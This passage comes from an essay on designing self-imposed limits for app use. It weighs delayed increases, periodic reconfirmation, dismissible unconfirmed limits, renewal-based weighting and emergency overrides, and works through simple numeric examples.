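A common proposal is to let people tighten a limit immediately but loosen it only after a delay. British regulators require gambling sites to do something similar with deposit limits, where an increase takes effect only after 24 hours and a second confirmation. Because of the delay, a person who raises a limit is deciding only about future use, so the person in the first example would, at eleven tonight, turn down a higher limit that started tomorrow.

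A person whose life has changed would still ask for the higher limit, and would get it a day late. Suppose someone with a hard limit of 2 hours starts a job that leaves their evenings free and now enjoys the app more, so that the 4 in the formula becomes 6. The right amount is now 4 hours, and under the old limit they lose 2 units an evening. With no limit they would stay for 5 hours and lose only 0.5. An outdated limit can therefore be much worse than none, but with a one-day delay they lose those 2 units on only one evening.

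Letting users lower a limit at once but making them wait a day to raise it can cause another problem. Users may lower the limit in a moment of regret on a bad morning, and if this happens repeatedly, the limit may drift below what they want on most calm days. A platform could make a sudden reduction lapse after a week unless the user confirms it, but a user who needs the stricter limit would then have to remember to confirm it.

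Periodic reconfirmation deals with limits people have forgotten. Once a month, the app could show how often the limit had stopped the user and ask them to enter a number for the next one, because a button marked "keep" would mostly measure inertia. It could also vary when it asks. If someone gives similar answers after lunch, on a Sunday and after a late night, the worry that Infante and colleagues raise about shifting preferences is weaker. If the answers range from 20 minutes to two hours, there may be no stable preference to enforce. Consistent answers would still not resolve Bernheim and Rangel's objection, since the user gives all of them away from the moment when the limit takes effect.

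Much depends on what happens if the user doesn't reply. Ending the limit will take it away from people who wanted it but put off small tasks, while continuing it may leave people stuck with a limit that no longer fits their circumstances. In the example of the new job, the user would lose 60 units over 30 evenings under the old limit. A reasonable compromise is to make an unconfirmed hard limit dismissible. Someone with a new schedule could then dismiss it with a tap, while someone who still wanted the hard limit would at least see a message and could restore it the next morning.

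The last proposal is to give a limit more weight the longer the user keeps it, because a limit kept for a year seems less likely to be a whim. Time alone should count for little, since people also keep limits that don't bind, that they dismiss every night, or that they wrongly believe are working. Repeated, deliberate renewals of a limit that stops some use are better evidence of a considered preference.

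Old limits are also more likely to be out of date. If a user's circumstances have a 2 percent chance of changing in any week, the chance that they have changed at least once is about 65 percent after a year. If a rule made a limit harder to lift each month, the limit would be hardest to lift when the user was most likely to have a good reason to lift it. A platform could avoid this by giving a limit more weight each time the user renews it and gradually reducing that weight between renewals.

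All of these rules handle lasting changes better than sudden ones. Someone who can't sleep in a hospital waiting room needs more time tonight, not a higher limit tomorrow. A platform could let users choose in advance to allow themselves a few immediate extensions, perhaps two a week. Some people would use both on ordinary temptation early in the week and have none left for the hospital, so a hard limit would still need an emergency override. Making that override easier to use would bring the limit closer to one that the user can simply dismiss.
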